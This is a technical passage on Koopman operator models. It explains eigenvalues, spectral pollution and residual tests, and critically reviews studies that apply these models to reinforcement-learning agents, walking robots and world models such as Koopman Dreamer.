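The model's predictions were tested on a system much like the running example, using 100 transitions and measuring only x1 + x2. The bilinear model predicted better than a linear input model in every setting, and the linear model's error sometimes grew very quickly. If the full state had been available, the observables x1, x2 and x1² would have given this system an exact linear input model. Histories and their squares do not, because the action's effect on a squared measurement depends on the state. The error bound did not apply in two of the three settings, because they would have needed ranks of 401 and 461, which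 100 transitions cannot provide.

### What a given neural policy would need

All of these guarantees cover controllers that the solver designed. The solver chooses the controller and V together, so it can find a controller for which a proof exists. A policy trained by reinforcement learning is already fixed, and even if it works, there may be no V of the required form for it.

The same argument could in principle be applied to a fixed policy p, with the solver searching only for V. The policy would have to output exactly the action that holds the system at the goal. Trained networks rarely do, so one would first have to locate the equilibrium that the real loop settles into and measure everything from there. One would also need a linear approximation to the policy with its own proportional error bound,

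p(x) = Kψ(x) + q(x), with ‖q(x)‖ ≤ c_p ‖ψ(x)‖,

which neural-network verification tools could try to establish over a region. The term q then enters the matrix inequality as one more error. Finally, the bound on the environment model has to hold for the states and actions that this policy produces.

The clipped loop on the line x1 = 0 shows what such a certificate might look like. Let the environment model be x2' = 1.2 x2 + u, with c_x = c_u = 0.05, and write the policy as u = −k x2, where k may vary with the state. Each step is certain to shrink |x2| if

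|1.2 − k| + 0.05 + 0.05k < 1,

which holds for k between about 0.26 and 2.05. The clipped policy has k = 0.7 near the goal and k = 1/|x2| once the limit takes effect, so the condition holds as long as |x2| is below 3.8. The true boundary is at 5, and the model's error margin accounts for the difference.

This certificate depends on the policy only through the range of k. The proof still holds after any retraining that keeps k in that range over the same region. The policy u = −0.2 x2 puts k outside that range, and under it x2 never returns to zero.

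Certifying a property of the environment alone is another way to keep a proof valid after retraining. Xu, Sivaranjani and Gupta (2025), in *Learning Neural Koopman Operators with Dissipativity Guarantees*, study dissipativity, meaning that a kind of stored energy never rises by more than the actions supply. If the environment is dissipative and the policy satisfies a matching condition, the loop is stable by standard control theory, so only the policy needs a new check after retraining. They stress that a model can be dissipative and predict well even when the system itself is not dissipative. To guarantee that the system is dissipative, their theorem requires the model to be dissipative with a margin that outweighs the noise, the largest validation error and the gaps between samples. The result excludes a ball around the equilibrium, because these errors do not vanish there. They demonstrated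 the method on a simulated Duffing oscillator.

One can also make the policy an input to the operator. Tang's earlier Koopman–Nemytskii operator takes descriptions of the state and the policy and returns a description of the next state, so a single fitted model can predict the closed loop's behavior under policies that were not in the data. Tang notes that this approach requires a family of policies with adjustable parameters and typically suits low-dimensional systems that are already partly understood; a policy network with a million weights is far from that setting.

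## What do the eigenvalues mean, and which can be trusted?

Many people fit a Koopman model to understand a system rather than to predict it. They use the eigenvalues of the fitted matrix to infer whether the closed loop is stable, how quickly it settles and at what frequency it oscillates. But the fitted matrix usually also has eigenvalues that correspond to nothing in the real loop, and these look like the others in a plain list.

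### Eigenvalue, eigenfunction and mode

Suppose that z' = Az is exact and that x = Cz. If a row vector wᵀ satisfies wᵀA = λwᵀ, then the observable φ(x) = wᵀψ(x) is an eigenfunction, because each step multiplies it by λ. The same λ also has a column vector v with Av = λv. If A has a full set of eigenvectors, scaled so that wᵀv = 1 for each pair, then every lifted state is the sum of the columns vⱼ weighted by φⱼ(x). Each multiplication by A multiplies the j-th term by λⱼ, so the state after n steps is

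xₙ = λ₁ⁿ φ₁(x₀) m₁ + λ₂ⁿ φ₂(x₀) m₂ + ..., where mⱼ = Cvⱼ.

This is the Koopman mode decomposition. The eigenvalue λⱼ determines how each term changes over time. The eigenfunction φⱼ is a coordinate on the state space, and its value at the initial state x₀ is the strength of the term. The mode mⱼ is a vector that describes the term's pattern across the measured quantities. Mezić and colleagues note that eigenvalues and eigenfunctions belong to the operator, while modes depend on what one measures. An engineer who logs motor currents instead of joint angles gets different modes with the same eigenvalues.

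Complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs and describe oscillations. If λ has length r and angle θ, the pair contributes a term of the form 2Rrⁿ cos(nθ + Θ) at step n, for constants R and Θ (Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko, 2024, *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails*). With r = 0.98 and θ = 0.1, the oscillation's amplitude shrinks by two percent per step, and a cycle takes about 63 steps.

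The running example's eigenvalues are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.5, the diagonal entries of its matrix. The eigenfunctions for 0.9 and 0.81 are x1 and x1². The time-to-reach method also used the eigenfunction for 0.5. To derive it, we try x2 + c x1². One step turns this into 0.5 x2 + (1 + 0.81c) x1², which is half of the original if 1 + 0.81c = 0.5c, so c = −1/0.31, or about −3.226.

| Eigenvalue | Eigenfunction | Mode in (x1, x2) | Steps to halve |
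|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | x1 | (1, 0) | 6.6 |
| 0.81 | x1² | (0, 3.226) | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | x2 − 3.226 x1² | (0, 1) | 1 |

The loop has only two processes, although the table seems to list three. Products of eigenfunctions are also eigenfunctions, and their eigenvalues multiply. The eigenvalue 0.81 is 0.9², so it adds no new time scale. With a larger dictionary we would also find 0.729, 0.45, 0.25 and so on. Anyone counting eigenvalues to find the number of processes in a system should first remove such products.

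### What the level sets show

A level set of an eigenfunction φ is the set of states where φ has a given value. One step takes every state with φ = c to a state with φ = λc, so states that start on the same level set share a level set at every later step. In the running example, the level set φ = 0 of the eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.5 is the parabola x2 = 3.226 x1². A state on the parabola never leaves it, and the vertical distance from any other state to the parabola halves at every step.

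If the eigenvalue is 1, the eigenfunction is a conserved quantity, such as the energy of a frictionless pendulum, so every trajectory stays on one level set. The step functions that OPAL uses to find basins are of this kind.

If the eigenvalue is complex with magnitude 1, the eigenfunction can serve as a clock. In the earlier planar example, whose trajectories spiral onto a circle, the value of the eigenfunction cos θ + i sin θ only rotates. It is constant along each ray from the origin, so two states on the same ray stay in phase, even if one is far from the cycle. The other eigenfunction, 1/r² − 1, is constant on each circle around the origin, and states on the same circle approach the cycle at the same rate. For a walking robot, eigenfunctions like these would separate the phase of the stride from the recovery after a push.

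### Stable eigenvalues can hide a peak

All three eigenvalues of the running example are below 1, and since the model is exact, every trajectory converges to zero. But it may move away first. From x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the decomposition gives

x2 after n steps = 3.226 × (0.81ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ),

which is 0, 1, 1.31, 1.31, 1.19 and then declines. At the start, the terms for 0.81 and 0.5 contribute +3.226 and −3.226 to x2 and cancel. The negative term dies out faster, which leaves the positive one exposed. If the unsafe region began at x2 = 1.2, this loop would enter it on the second step, with every eigenvalue comfortably stable.

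The eigenvalues also don't limit how high the peak can be. If the environment added 10 x1² to x2 instead of x1², the matrix would have the same eigenvalues, but x2 would reach 13.1. The reachable sets computed earlier include such peaks because they use the powers of A, not just its eigenvalues.

This transient growth is possible because the eigenvectors are far from perpendicular. Those for 0.81 and 0.5 are only 17 degrees apart. Matrices and operators with this property are called non-normal, and their eigenvalues can be sensitive to small errors. For example, the entry of A for the effect of x2 on the next x1² should be zero. If fitting error made it 0.095, the eigenvalue 0.81 would rise to 1, the edge of instability. In the version with 10 x1², an error of 0.0095 would be enough.

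The ε-pseudospectrum describes this sensitivity. It contains all the values that eigenvalues can take under errors of size up to ε in the matrix or operator. Colbrook, Drmač and Horning (2025) recommend it in *An Introductory Guide to Koopman Learning* for detecting transients that the eigenvalues don't show.

### Eigenvalues that come from the dictionary

Adding x2² to the running example's dictionary gave the fitted matrix a fourth eigenvalue of about 0.158. This is a false decay rate, an example of spectral pollution. The polynomial eigenfunctions of this loop have eigenvalues that are products of whole powers of 0.9 and 0.5, and 0.158 isn't one of them.

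The fourth eigenvalue changes with the size of the square from which we take the data, while 0.9, 0.81 and 0.5 stay the same:

| Range of x1 and x2 | Fourth eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.249 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.158 |
| −2 to 2 | −0.117 |
| −4 to 4 | −1.22 |

Near the origin, the fourth eigenvalue is close to 0.25, the true value for the square of the third eigenfunction. On the largest square it is −1.22, which would mean an oscillation that changes sign and grows by 22 percent at every step. Someone judging stability from this model's eigenvalues would wrongly conclude that the loop is unstable.

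These values are already calculated assuming unlimited data. The fitted matrix approximates K followed by a projection onto the dictionary's span. More transitions only bring the matrix closer to that projected operator, whose eigenvalues may differ from those of K.

A larger dictionary doesn't reliably fix the problem either. Predictions for any one observable improve as the dictionary grows to include everything relevant, but the rate differs between observables, and predictions for some combinations near the edge of the dictionary can remain badly wrong. This is why Colbrook and colleagues warn in their guide that better predictions do not imply better eigenvalues. Their example applies EDMD to a frictionless Duffing oscillator, using 50 radial basis functions and 20,000 transitions. Nothing decays in this system, so its true spectrum lies on the unit circle, but most of the EDMD eigenvalues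 are spurious.

### Spectrum that the matrix misses

The spectrum of an operator on an infinite-dimensional space can include more than eigenvalues. It also contains each number λ for which some observables come arbitrarily close to being eigenfunctions with eigenvalue λ. A fitted matrix can miss all of these numbers. *Avoiding spectral pollution for transfer operators using residuals* (2025) calls this spectral invisibility.

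Colbrook and Townsend (2021) give an extreme case in *Rigorous data-driven computation of spectral properties of Koopman operators for dynamical systems*. The state is an integer that goes up by one at every step, and each dictionary function equals 1 at a single integer and 0 elsewhere. K turns the function for the integer j into the function for j − 1. If the dictionary covers only a finite run of consecutive integers, K turns the function for the smallest one into a function outside the dictionary, so the matrix sends it to zero. Applying the matrix enough times sends every function to zero, so its only eigenvalue is 0, while the true spectrum is the whole unit circle.

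The dictionary contains the missing information. For every angle θ, some combination of its functions equals cos θk + i sin θk at the integers k from 1 to N, and 0 elsewhere. One step rotates this combination by θ, except for errors at the two ends. The total error is √(2/N) relative to the combination's size, or 0.1 for N = 200 functions. None of these rotations appears among the matrix's eigenvalues.

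### Testing an eigenvalue with one more matrix

A test has to check an eigenvalue together with its fitted eigenfunction, because the eigenvalue alone can be right by accident. With evenly spread data, DMD on (x1, x2) gives x2' = 0.5 x2. The eigenvalue 0.5 is correct, but the fitted eigenfunction, x2, is wrong. Starting from (1, 0), the fitted model predicts that x2 stays at 0, while in the real loop it rises to 1 in one step.

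Colbrook and Townsend's method, residual DMD, measures how far a candidate is from being an eigenfunction. Let the candidate be g = cᵀψ with eigenvalue λ. For a true pair, g(y) = λg(x) on every transition from x to y. The sum of the squared errors is

Σ (cᵀψ(y) − λcᵀψ(x))² = cᵀ(L − 2λH + λ²G)c,

where G and H are the matrices from the EDMD fit and L is the sum of ψ(y)ψ(y)ᵀ, as in the multi-step error bounds. (For complex numbers the bracket becomes L − λ̄H − λHᵀ + |λ|²G, and the c on the right becomes its conjugate.) Dividing by cᵀGc, the sum of g(x)², and taking the square root gives the relative residual.

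The test is meaningful because L contains the true next values of the observables, including the part outside the dictionary's span. If we tested the candidate against the fitted matrix instead, every eigenvector of that matrix would pass with a residual of zero.

For a pair that comes from EDMD, cᵀHc equals λcᵀGc, and the formula simplifies to

residual² = cᵀLc / cᵀGc − |λ|²

(with the same conjugate for complex c). The first term is the factor by which the mean square of g changes in one step, and the second is the factor the eigenvalue predicts. For the spurious eigenvalue 0.158 these are 0.087 and 0.025, so the residual is 0.25, larger than the eigenvalue itself. The fourth eigenvalue's residuals are 0.04, 0.25, 0.66 and 0.85, from the smallest square in the table to the largest. The three true pairs always have a residual of zero. The DMD pair has a residual of 0.77 even though its eigenvalue,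 0.5, is correct.

The simplest version of the method discards every pair whose residual exceeds a tolerance ε. Colbrook and Townsend prove that, with unlimited data, all remaining eigenvalues lie in the ε-pseudospectrum of K. They are then within ε of the true spectrum if K is normal, but can be further away if it isn't. *Koopman Analysis of Sea Surface Temperature with a Signature Kernel* (2026) instead discards a fixed number of conjugate pairs, those with the largest residuals.

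Filtering cannot recover missing spectrum. In the integer example, it returns nothing for any tolerance below 1. Colbrook and Townsend therefore have a second algorithm, which finds the observable with the smallest residual for each complex number in a grid. For a frictionless pendulum and 964 dictionary functions, it found observables with residuals of at most 0.05 at four chosen rotation speeds.

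### What a small residual guarantees

An observable with a relative residual of at most ε is called an ε-pseudoeigenfunction. Suppose g has size 1 and Kg = λg + e, where e has size at most ε. Applying K repeatedly gives

Kⁿg − λⁿg = λⁿ⁻¹e + λⁿ⁻²Ke + ... + Kⁿ⁻¹e.

If neither applying K nor multiplying by λ increases the size of an observable, each of the n terms has size at most ε, so the total error is at most nε. With ε = 0.01, the observable follows λⁿ to within 0.2 for 20 steps. The prediction is useful for roughly 1/ε steps.

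The condition on K often fails for trained agents. The size of an observable here is an average over the data. A loop that draws many states towards a goal crowds them into a small region, and if an observable is large there, K can increase its size. The running example shrinks every area to 45 percent at each step. If the data are spread evenly over a region that the loop never leaves, K can therefore enlarge an observable by a factor of √(1/0.45), or about 1.49, per step. For λ close to 1, the error bound after 20 steps is then about 6,000ε instead of 20ε.

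Even a small residual can be too large for terms that decay quickly. With λ = 0.5, the predicted value after ten steps is about 0.001, so an error of 0.01 would be about ten times the value itself. The residual is also an average, so, like any L2 bound, it can be small even when the error at some states is large.

Like the principal angles, the residuals are misleadingly close to zero if the dictionary has nearly as many functions as there are transitions. Colbrook, Ayton and Szőke (2022) solve this in *Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition* by choosing the dictionary on one set of data and computing the residuals on another.

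They applied the method to a thin jet of air blown along a wall, recorded at 12,000 velocity fields per second. They built a dictionary of 2,000 functions from 2,000 snapshots of one run and computed the residuals from 12,000 snapshots of another. A tolerance of 0.5 left 656 modes, about a third of the total. They chose this loose tolerance to remove only the most severe pollution. Not all 656 modes can be trusted, because a residual of 0.5 guarantees very little beyond two steps, or a sixth of a millisecond.

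Their experiment with recordings of the sound from a laser-induced plasma shows more directly that residuals are useful. They fitted the model to 50 recordings and tested it on five others. When they kept only 40 modes, choosing those with the smallest residuals gave much better forecasts than the usual rule of choosing those with the largest eigenvalues.

### Can a person recognise a mode?

Modes are easiest to recognise when the measurements form a picture and the frequency is known independently. Vortices break away at a steady rate behind a cylinder in a slow flow. One pair of eigenvalues gives this rate, the other pairs give multiples of it, and each mode is a map of velocities that an engineer can compare with the visible vortices. Colbrook and colleagues likewise connect modes of Arctic sea ice with the decline of the ice and with particular regions on a map.

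The modes of the wall jet are harder to label. Colbrook and colleagues suggest that one may be a shear layer travelling over the boundary layer, and that another may be the breakdown of that structure. A small residual is evidence that a pattern evolves coherently, but not that such a label is correct. Testing the label would require changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the mode changes as expected.

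A single mode may also describe something that never occurs on its own. In the running example, the two terms in x2 start at +3.226 and −3.226, so x2 itself starts at zero. Neither term alone describes the behaviour of x2, because only their sum is observable.

The dictionary affects modes more than it affects eigenvalues. For the cylinder, the first two modes computed with 200 linear observables agreed closely with those computed with 400 nonlinear ones. The twentieth modes had little in common, even though the linear dictionary gave accurate eigenvalues up to about the thirty-fifth. A mode is a coefficient in an expansion of the measured state, so it depends on all the other eigenfunctions in the expansion.

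The sampled states matter just as much. In the running example, the DMD model fitted to three transitions and the one fitted to evenly spread data both have the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5. But the eigenfunction for 0.5 is x2 − 4.5 x1 in the first model and x2 in the second, and both are wrong. Before naming a mode, a modeller should at least refit with another dictionary and another sample of states, and check that the eigenfunction and the mode stay the same.

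### What a neural encoder does to the meaning

With a learned encoder and decoder, even an exact eigenvalue can be arbitrary. Suppose the state is just x1, with x1' = 0.9 x1. An encoder could output x1³, and the decoder could take the cube root. The lifted dynamics are then z' = 0.729z, all predictions are perfect, and the residual is zero because x1³ is an eigenfunction. If the encoder used another power of |x1| and kept the sign, the eigenvalue could be any number between 0 and 1. Two training runs could therefore give equally good models with different decay rates.

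Including the state in z, as Li and colleagues do for walking robots, removes this freedom, because an exact model must then have 0.9 as an eigenvalue. Rotation speeds are less arbitrary even when z leaves out the state. A continuous encoder can multiply a frequency by a whole number but can't change it to an arbitrary value, because only whole-number powers of cos θ + i sin θ are continuous around the circle.

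A model with a nonlinear decoder also has no modes. Modes are fixed patterns, one per eigenvalue, that sum to the state, and this sum requires a linear readout x = Cz. With a nonlinear decoder, the effect of one latent coordinate on the predicted state depends on the values of the others, so no fixed pattern belongs to an eigenvalue. The eigenfunctions are still well defined, but each is the output of a network, and its level sets are hard to inspect when the state has more than two or three variables.

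Colbrook, Ayton and Szőke point out that residuals can also test dictionaries learned by neural networks, provided the test uses new transitions. The test can show that a learned observable grows, decays or rotates as its eigenvalue predicts. To find out what the observable represents, a person still has to compare it with quantities they understand, such as the distance to a goal or the phase of a stride.

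## What have Koopman models shown about trained agents?

Few researchers have fitted a Koopman model to an already trained agent to learn about that agent. Most use the models to build a new controller or to help train an agent. The published results are mainly eigenvalues and average prediction errors, and none of the studies below bounds the model's error relative to the real loop of agent and environment over a stated set of states.

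### Two numbers that change during training

Redman (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control*, fitted linear models to agents at successive stages of training. The agents learned three standard tasks. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. In Acrobot, it applies torque to the joint between two hanging links to swing the free end above a line. In LunarLander, it fires engines to land a small craft. Redman trained 25 agents on each task with each of two algorithms, PPO and A2C (advantage actor-critic). The procedure was:

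1. Save each agent five times during training. On CartPole this was every 200 epochs.
2. Run 100 new trials with each saved agent and record the states and actions.
3. Lift each state by adding time delays, four on CartPole and five on the other tasks.
4. Fit z' = Az + Bu by DMD with control. The input u is a list with a 1 for the chosen action and a 0 for every other action.
5. Compute two numbers from A and B.

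One number is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of A. If it is below 1, everything in the model decays when there is no input. The other is the rank of the controllability matrix,

[B, AB, A²B, ..., Aⁿ⁻¹B],

divided by the number n of lifted variables. An input u moves the lifted state by Bu one step later, and this change becomes ABu after two steps, so the columns are the directions in which inputs can push the model. A value of 1 means that suitable inputs could take the model to any lifted state within n steps.

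On CartPole, the PPO agents soon earned more reward than the A2C agents, and their largest eigenvalue was closer to 1. The A2C agents' reward hardly changed for 1,000 epochs, but towards the end of that period their largest eigenvalue fell and their rank rose. When Redman trained A2C agents for another 1,000 epochs, their reward began to rise after epoch 1,000 and was much higher by epoch 1,600. Redman suggests that the largest eigenvalue and the rank may be hidden progress measures, quantities that show improvement before the reward does.

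The better agents on LunarLander also had a smaller largest eigenvalue and a higher rank, which Redman interprets as greater stability and controllability. On Acrobot, the largest eigenvalue also fell as agents improved, but Redman interprets this as a loss of stability, because the agent has to fling the links upwards rather than hold them still. In a linear model, a smaller largest eigenvalue always means faster decay in the long run. Whether that is good depends on the task, so we can't judge an agent's performance from this eigenvalue without knowing what the task requires.

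### What is A measuring?

In a model with inputs, A is supposed to describe the environment and B is supposed to describe the effect of the actions. The environment does not change during training, so a correct A should not change much unless the agent moves to states with different dynamics.

That exception barely applies to CartPole. The standard simulator ends a trial when the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees, and the equations are almost linear within that range. Without a push, the pole's tilt grows by about 8 percent per step, so an accurate A should have an eigenvalue of about 1.08, whichever agent supplied the data. If the largest eigenvalue changes during training, something other than the environment is affecting the fit.

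The policy is an obvious possible explanation. When actions depend on the state, it is harder to separate the state's effect (A) from the action's effect (B), as in the running example. Agents usually act less randomly as they train, so this problem may get worse and move A towards the closed loop's behaviour. That change would still be information about the agent, but a closed-loop model z' = Az would measure that behaviour more directly.

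The fitting procedure could also contribute. On CartPole, Redman used a truncation setting of 0.95, which keeps only the directions that account for 95 percent of the variation in the data. The size of A can then differ between checkpoints, and the fit may partly discard the tilt, which never exceeds 0.21 radians. The rank calculation also treats the entries of u as independent inputs of any size, but a CartPole agent can only choose between two fixed pushes.

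Redman required a mean squared reconstruction error below 0.01. If the error is measured in the task's own units, this threshold allows a typical error of 0.1, about half the tilt at which a CartPole trial ends. The threshold also limits only the average over visited states, so the error at a particular state can be larger. A residual test would be a better check on the eigenvalues.

The paper also assumes that the Koopman operator's spectrum consists only of eigenvalues, on the grounds that an agent that performs well should not be chaotic. But the early checkpoints come from agents that do not yet perform well, and Acrobot without a controller is a double pendulum, a standard example of a chaotic system.

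### Would the measures predict reward?

The CartPole result is one successful forecast, and a fairly easy one, since further training often raises an agent's reward. The plateau was also in the median reward, which can stay flat while a growing minority of trials last longer. In that case, the mean reward would have shown the improvement too.

A convincing test would require forecasts for individual agents. Redman averages over 25 agents, but if the measures are predictive, the agents whose eigenvalue falls first should also see their reward rise first. Researchers would have to fix the forecasting rule in advance and test it on new training runs, including some in which the plateau never ends. Such runs might resemble those of the A2C agents on LunarLander, whose two measures stopped improving after an early change and whose reward stayed below that of the PPO agents. Redman notes that the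 small number of checkpoints limits conclusions about timing.

The measures should also outperform simpler ones from the same trials, such as mean reward, trial length, the spread of the tilt and the randomness of the actions. For example, an eigenvalue that only reflects how long the pole stays up adds no information beyond trial length.

To find the source of the trend, one could repeat the fit with random actions mixed in, using the same starting states and the same number of lifted variables at every checkpoint. If A then stops changing, the original trend came from the policy or the fitting procedure. It might still predict reward, but we could no longer call it a change in the stability of the environment model.

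### Ranking two algorithms by one number

In *Koopman-Based Generalization of Deep Reinforcement Learning With Application to Wireless Communications*, Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang (2025) tried to measure how well trained agents cope with a changed environment. Their agents steer a drone that provides network coverage to 20 moving users. They used DMD to fit a closed-loop model x' = Kx to the average state, and represented a change in the environment as a disturbance added at every step.

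The matrix (e^(iω)I − K)⁻¹ gives the state's response to a disturbance that oscillates at frequency ω. The H-infinity norm is the largest factor by which this matrix amplifies a disturbance, across all frequencies. Termehchi and colleagues report a norm of 2,914 for soft actor-critic (SAC), another standard algorithm, and 14,545 for PPO. They conclude that a changed environment can harm PPO more than SAC.

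The eigenvalues in the same paper do not support this ranking. The five largest for each algorithm lie slightly outside the unit circle, so in both models the effect of a disturbance can grow forever and no finite worst case exists. Applying the formula anyway gives an amplification of at least 1 divided by an eigenvalue's distance from the unit circle. One of SAC's eigenvalues, 1.0000035 + 0.0016401i, is 0.0000048 away, so SAC's norm must be above 200,000, about 70 times the reported value. For PPO the same calculation gives at least 12,000, which is consistent with the reported figure. A search over too few frequencies could have missed SAC's very narrow peak.

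It is also unclear whether the eigenvalues describe the agents. The state consists of the positions of the users and the drone, and 40 of its 42 horizontal coordinates belong to users, whose movements the drone does not influence.

Termehchi and colleagues then directly changed the users' speed, the radio noise and the signal absorption in the environment, and PPO lost more of its reward than SAC. This is evidence about the two agents, but it comes from running them and requires no Koopman model. It only weakly supports the norm, because even a meaningless number would rank two algorithms correctly half the time. The noise and absorption also change the reward at a given position rather than how anything moves, so a disturbance added to the state does not represent them.

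### Comparing the networks inside agents

Many agents have a recurrent network whose activity serves as a memory. In *InputDSA*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) developed a method for comparing such networks. The state is the network's activity, and the input is what the agent observes. The environment therefore supplies the input, which is usually the agent's role.

Two networks can do the same computation with differently arranged neurons, so their matrices cannot be compared entry by entry. InputDSA fits A and B for each network and builds their controllability matrices, M₁ and M₂. It then finds the rotation or reflection C that minimizes ‖CM₁ − M₂‖. The difference between CA₁Cᵀ and A₂ measures how much the networks' internal dynamics differ, and the difference between CB₁ and B₂ measures how differently they respond to input.

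Huang and colleagues first tested the method on simulated networks with known answers. They combined two versions of the internal dynamics with two versions of the input response, and observed only 2 of 20 variables. In a sample test, ordinary DMD with control scored 0.68 for the internal dynamics and 0.19 for the inputs, where 1 means perfect separation into the correct groups. The input score was low because an input also acts through the hidden variables and reaches the visible ones later. A fitting method designed for partly observed systems raised the scores to 0.94 and 0.83.

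They then trained 15 simulated flies to find the source of an odour in a turbulent wind. The five best agents succeeded in 20 to 65 percent of trials, while the five worst never did. The best agents responded to input in similar ways, and their responses differed clearly from those of the worst. Inputs also excited more dimensions of the network in the best agents. The two groups' internal dynamics did not differ significantly.

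Another possible explanation is that an agent that never finds the source may encounter less odour, so its B is estimated from less varied data. Feeding the same recorded observations to all the networks would test this, and would also remove the feedback from an agent's actions to its observations. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that state and input are hard to separate when the input is a linear function of the state.

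*Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) compares agents built on reservoir networks, whose recurrent connections are not trained. The input includes each agent's previous action and reward. The previous action is not an independent input because it depends on earlier network activity.

### Predicting where a walking robot will go

In an earlier study, *Learning Koopman Dynamics for Safe Legged Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning-based Controller* (2024), Kim, Han and colleagues used a linear model for prediction, which is easier to test than an interpretation. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with PPO to follow velocity commands, then modelled the robot and its walking policy together. The model's state has six variables: two position coordinates, the heading, two velocities and the turning rate. Its input is the velocity command, so the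 model represents the legs, their contacts with the ground and the policy network only through its fitted matrices.

The data were 100 ten-second trajectories, recorded 50 times per second, with a new random command every half second. Random commands largely avoid the identification problem. Kim and colleagues also rotated the positions and commands into the robot's frame at the start of each sequence, which accounts for the product of speed and heading that a constant matrix B cannot represent.

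They compared predictions over sequences of 100 steps, or two seconds. The errors below are averages over all six variables, which have different units.

| Model | Average absolute error |
|---|---|
| Simple integration of the commands | 0.40 |
| Separate linear model for each direction | 0.27 |
| One linear model of all six variables | 0.07 |
| Polynomials up to degree three | 0.07 |
| 10 time delays | 0.06 |
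| 30 time delays | 0.04 |

The polynomials did not improve on the plain linear model. Thirty delays nearly halved the error, and the advantage persisted when the commands changed more or less often than in training. But Kim and colleagues say this model's error is nearly zero within the span of its delays. If the average counts those steps as predictions, part of the gain comes from states the model was given.

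The navigation experiments used the plain linear model because it was fast enough for real-time control. A planner used the model to choose velocity commands to avoid known obstacles, then measured the robot's state and planned again. The table gives the average number of collisions per run and the percentage of runs that reached the destination in time.

| Course | Integration | Separate models | One linear model |
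|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 70 cm gap | 1.65 (70%) | 1.95 (95%) | 1.30 (100%) |
| Corridor, 55 cm gap | 1.25 (55%) | 2.00 (100%) | 2.25 (95%) |
| Maze, 75 cm wide | 4.5 (90%) | 4.8 (100%) | 3.3 (100%) |
| Maze, 70 cm wide | 12.5 (70%) | 13.4 (100%) | 6.0 (100%) |

The single linear model had fewer collisions than the separate models on three of the four courses. The low count for integration in the narrow corridor is misleading, because many of those runs ended early when the robot fell. None of the models prevented all collisions. The planner represented the robot as circles 50 cm across, which left 2.5 cm on each side in the narrow corridor, and its obstacle constraints included no allowance for prediction error. Each course had only 10 or 20 runs, so small differences between the models could be due to chance.

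The separate models predicted almost four times worse than the single model but did about as well in the corridors. A controller that replans from fresh measurements can perform well even with a poor model. In *Koopman-Assisted Reinforcement Learning*, Rozwood, Mehrez and colleagues (2024) suspect that much of the early success of Koopman controllers came from replanning rather than accurate models.

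Later work on legged robots has mostly used Koopman models for other purposes, such as designing controllers or supplying extra inputs to a policy. The calibrated reachable sets for Hopper are closer to a safety guarantee, but not one for the PPO policy itself.

### Koopman models as part of training

Rozwood and colleagues used the operator to train agents. In reinforcement learning, the value V(x) is the discounted total of future rewards from state x. It satisfies V = r + γKV, where r is the reward and γ the discount factor, because KV is the value one step later. If the dictionary spans an invariant subspace that contains r, solving one linear system gives V for every starting state. In the running example with γ = 0.9 and x2 as the quantity to add up, the answer is

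V(x) = 1.82 x2 + 6.04 x1².

The method needs a different Koopman matrix for each action so that it can choose between them. Rozwood and colleagues obtained these matrices from products of state observables and action observables, and used them to build versions of two standard algorithms. The agents matched or beat standard soft actor-critic (SAC) on four test systems: a linear system, the Lorenz equations, flow past a cylinder and a noisy particle in a double well. The researchers warn that Koopman methods are generally not robust to a poor choice of dictionary, the set of observables. Their approach also depends more on an accurate model than a controller that keeps replanning does.

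More recent designs learn the dictionary as part of a world model, a learned model of the environment in which an agent can practise on imagined trajectories. *Koopman Dreamer* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) modifies DreamerV3, a widely used agent of this kind. It replaces the network that carries the agent's memory forward with blocks that each rotate and scale a pair of latent variables, and it limits the scaling factor so that errors do not grow too fast. The full update also contains products of state and action, a random component and a squashing function, so it is not a linear system that the usual verification tools could check.

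Li and colleagues measured how far the model's predictions drifted from recorded trajectories on nine simulated control tasks. Each model received 32 steps and then predicted 64 more from the recorded actions alone.

| Mean squared error | DreamerV3 | Koopman Dreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Observations, all 64 steps | 0.626 | 0.480 |
| Observations, step 64 | 0.796 | 0.695 |
| Reward, all 64 steps | 0.929 | 0.732 |
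| Reward, step 64 | 1.192 | 1.259 |
| Latent state, all 64 steps | 0.038 | 0.004 |

The latent error fell by 89 percent but the observation error by only 23 percent. The two models have different latent coordinates, so Li and colleagues rightly give more weight to the observation error. In a drone-navigation task, they also varied the limit on the scaling factor. The model with the strongest contraction had the smallest latent error but was not the best at predicting any observed quantity. Strong contraction can make latent trajectories look alike by erasing information the agent needs.

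The new agent scored higher than DreamerV3 on eight of the nine control tasks and reached its target in 73.8 percent of drone flights, compared with 53.8 percent for DreamerV3. The spectral limit may not be the main reason for these gains. Removing it made long predictions much worse but left the drone's success rate about the same, whereas removing the products of state and action cut the success rate to 8.8 percent. Li and colleagues also derive a bound on drift within the latent space, assuming a limit on the slope of the product terms. It does not bound the model's distance from the real environment.

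In *Why Koopman Structure Does Not Help Differentiable World Models*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison. They trained a simulated humanoid to imitate 40 recorded motion clips and changed only the world model, from an ordinary neural network to a bilinear Koopman model with 1,024 learned observables. The average return was 0.823 with the Koopman model and 0.830 with the ordinary network. On identical data, the Koopman model's one-step error was 1.3 to 1.6 times as large as the ordinary network's.

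Its long-horizon predictions failed completely. The largest eigenvalue of the lifted dynamics was around 2 in absolute value, so an error can grow several hundredfold in eight steps. The robot's real falling motion grows by only about 8 percent per step. A variant with a bounded matrix avoided this error growth, but a policy trained on its lifted predictions still barely learned. The best policies came from decoding the state and lifting it again at every imagined step, so that the linear dynamics were never used for more than one step at a time.

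Ge and colleagues trace most of the extra one-step error to the way the action enters the model. At a fixed state, their Koopman model is a straight-line function of the action. Suppose the true effect of an action u is u². Near u = 1 the best straight line is 2u − 1, and near u = 3 it is 6u − 9. The model's line is set by the state alone, so it fits well only if the state indicates which action the policy is about to take. In the humanoid data, the policy's intended action accounted for 99.7 percent of the variation in the actions, but the model's state did not include the goal and history that the intended action depended on.

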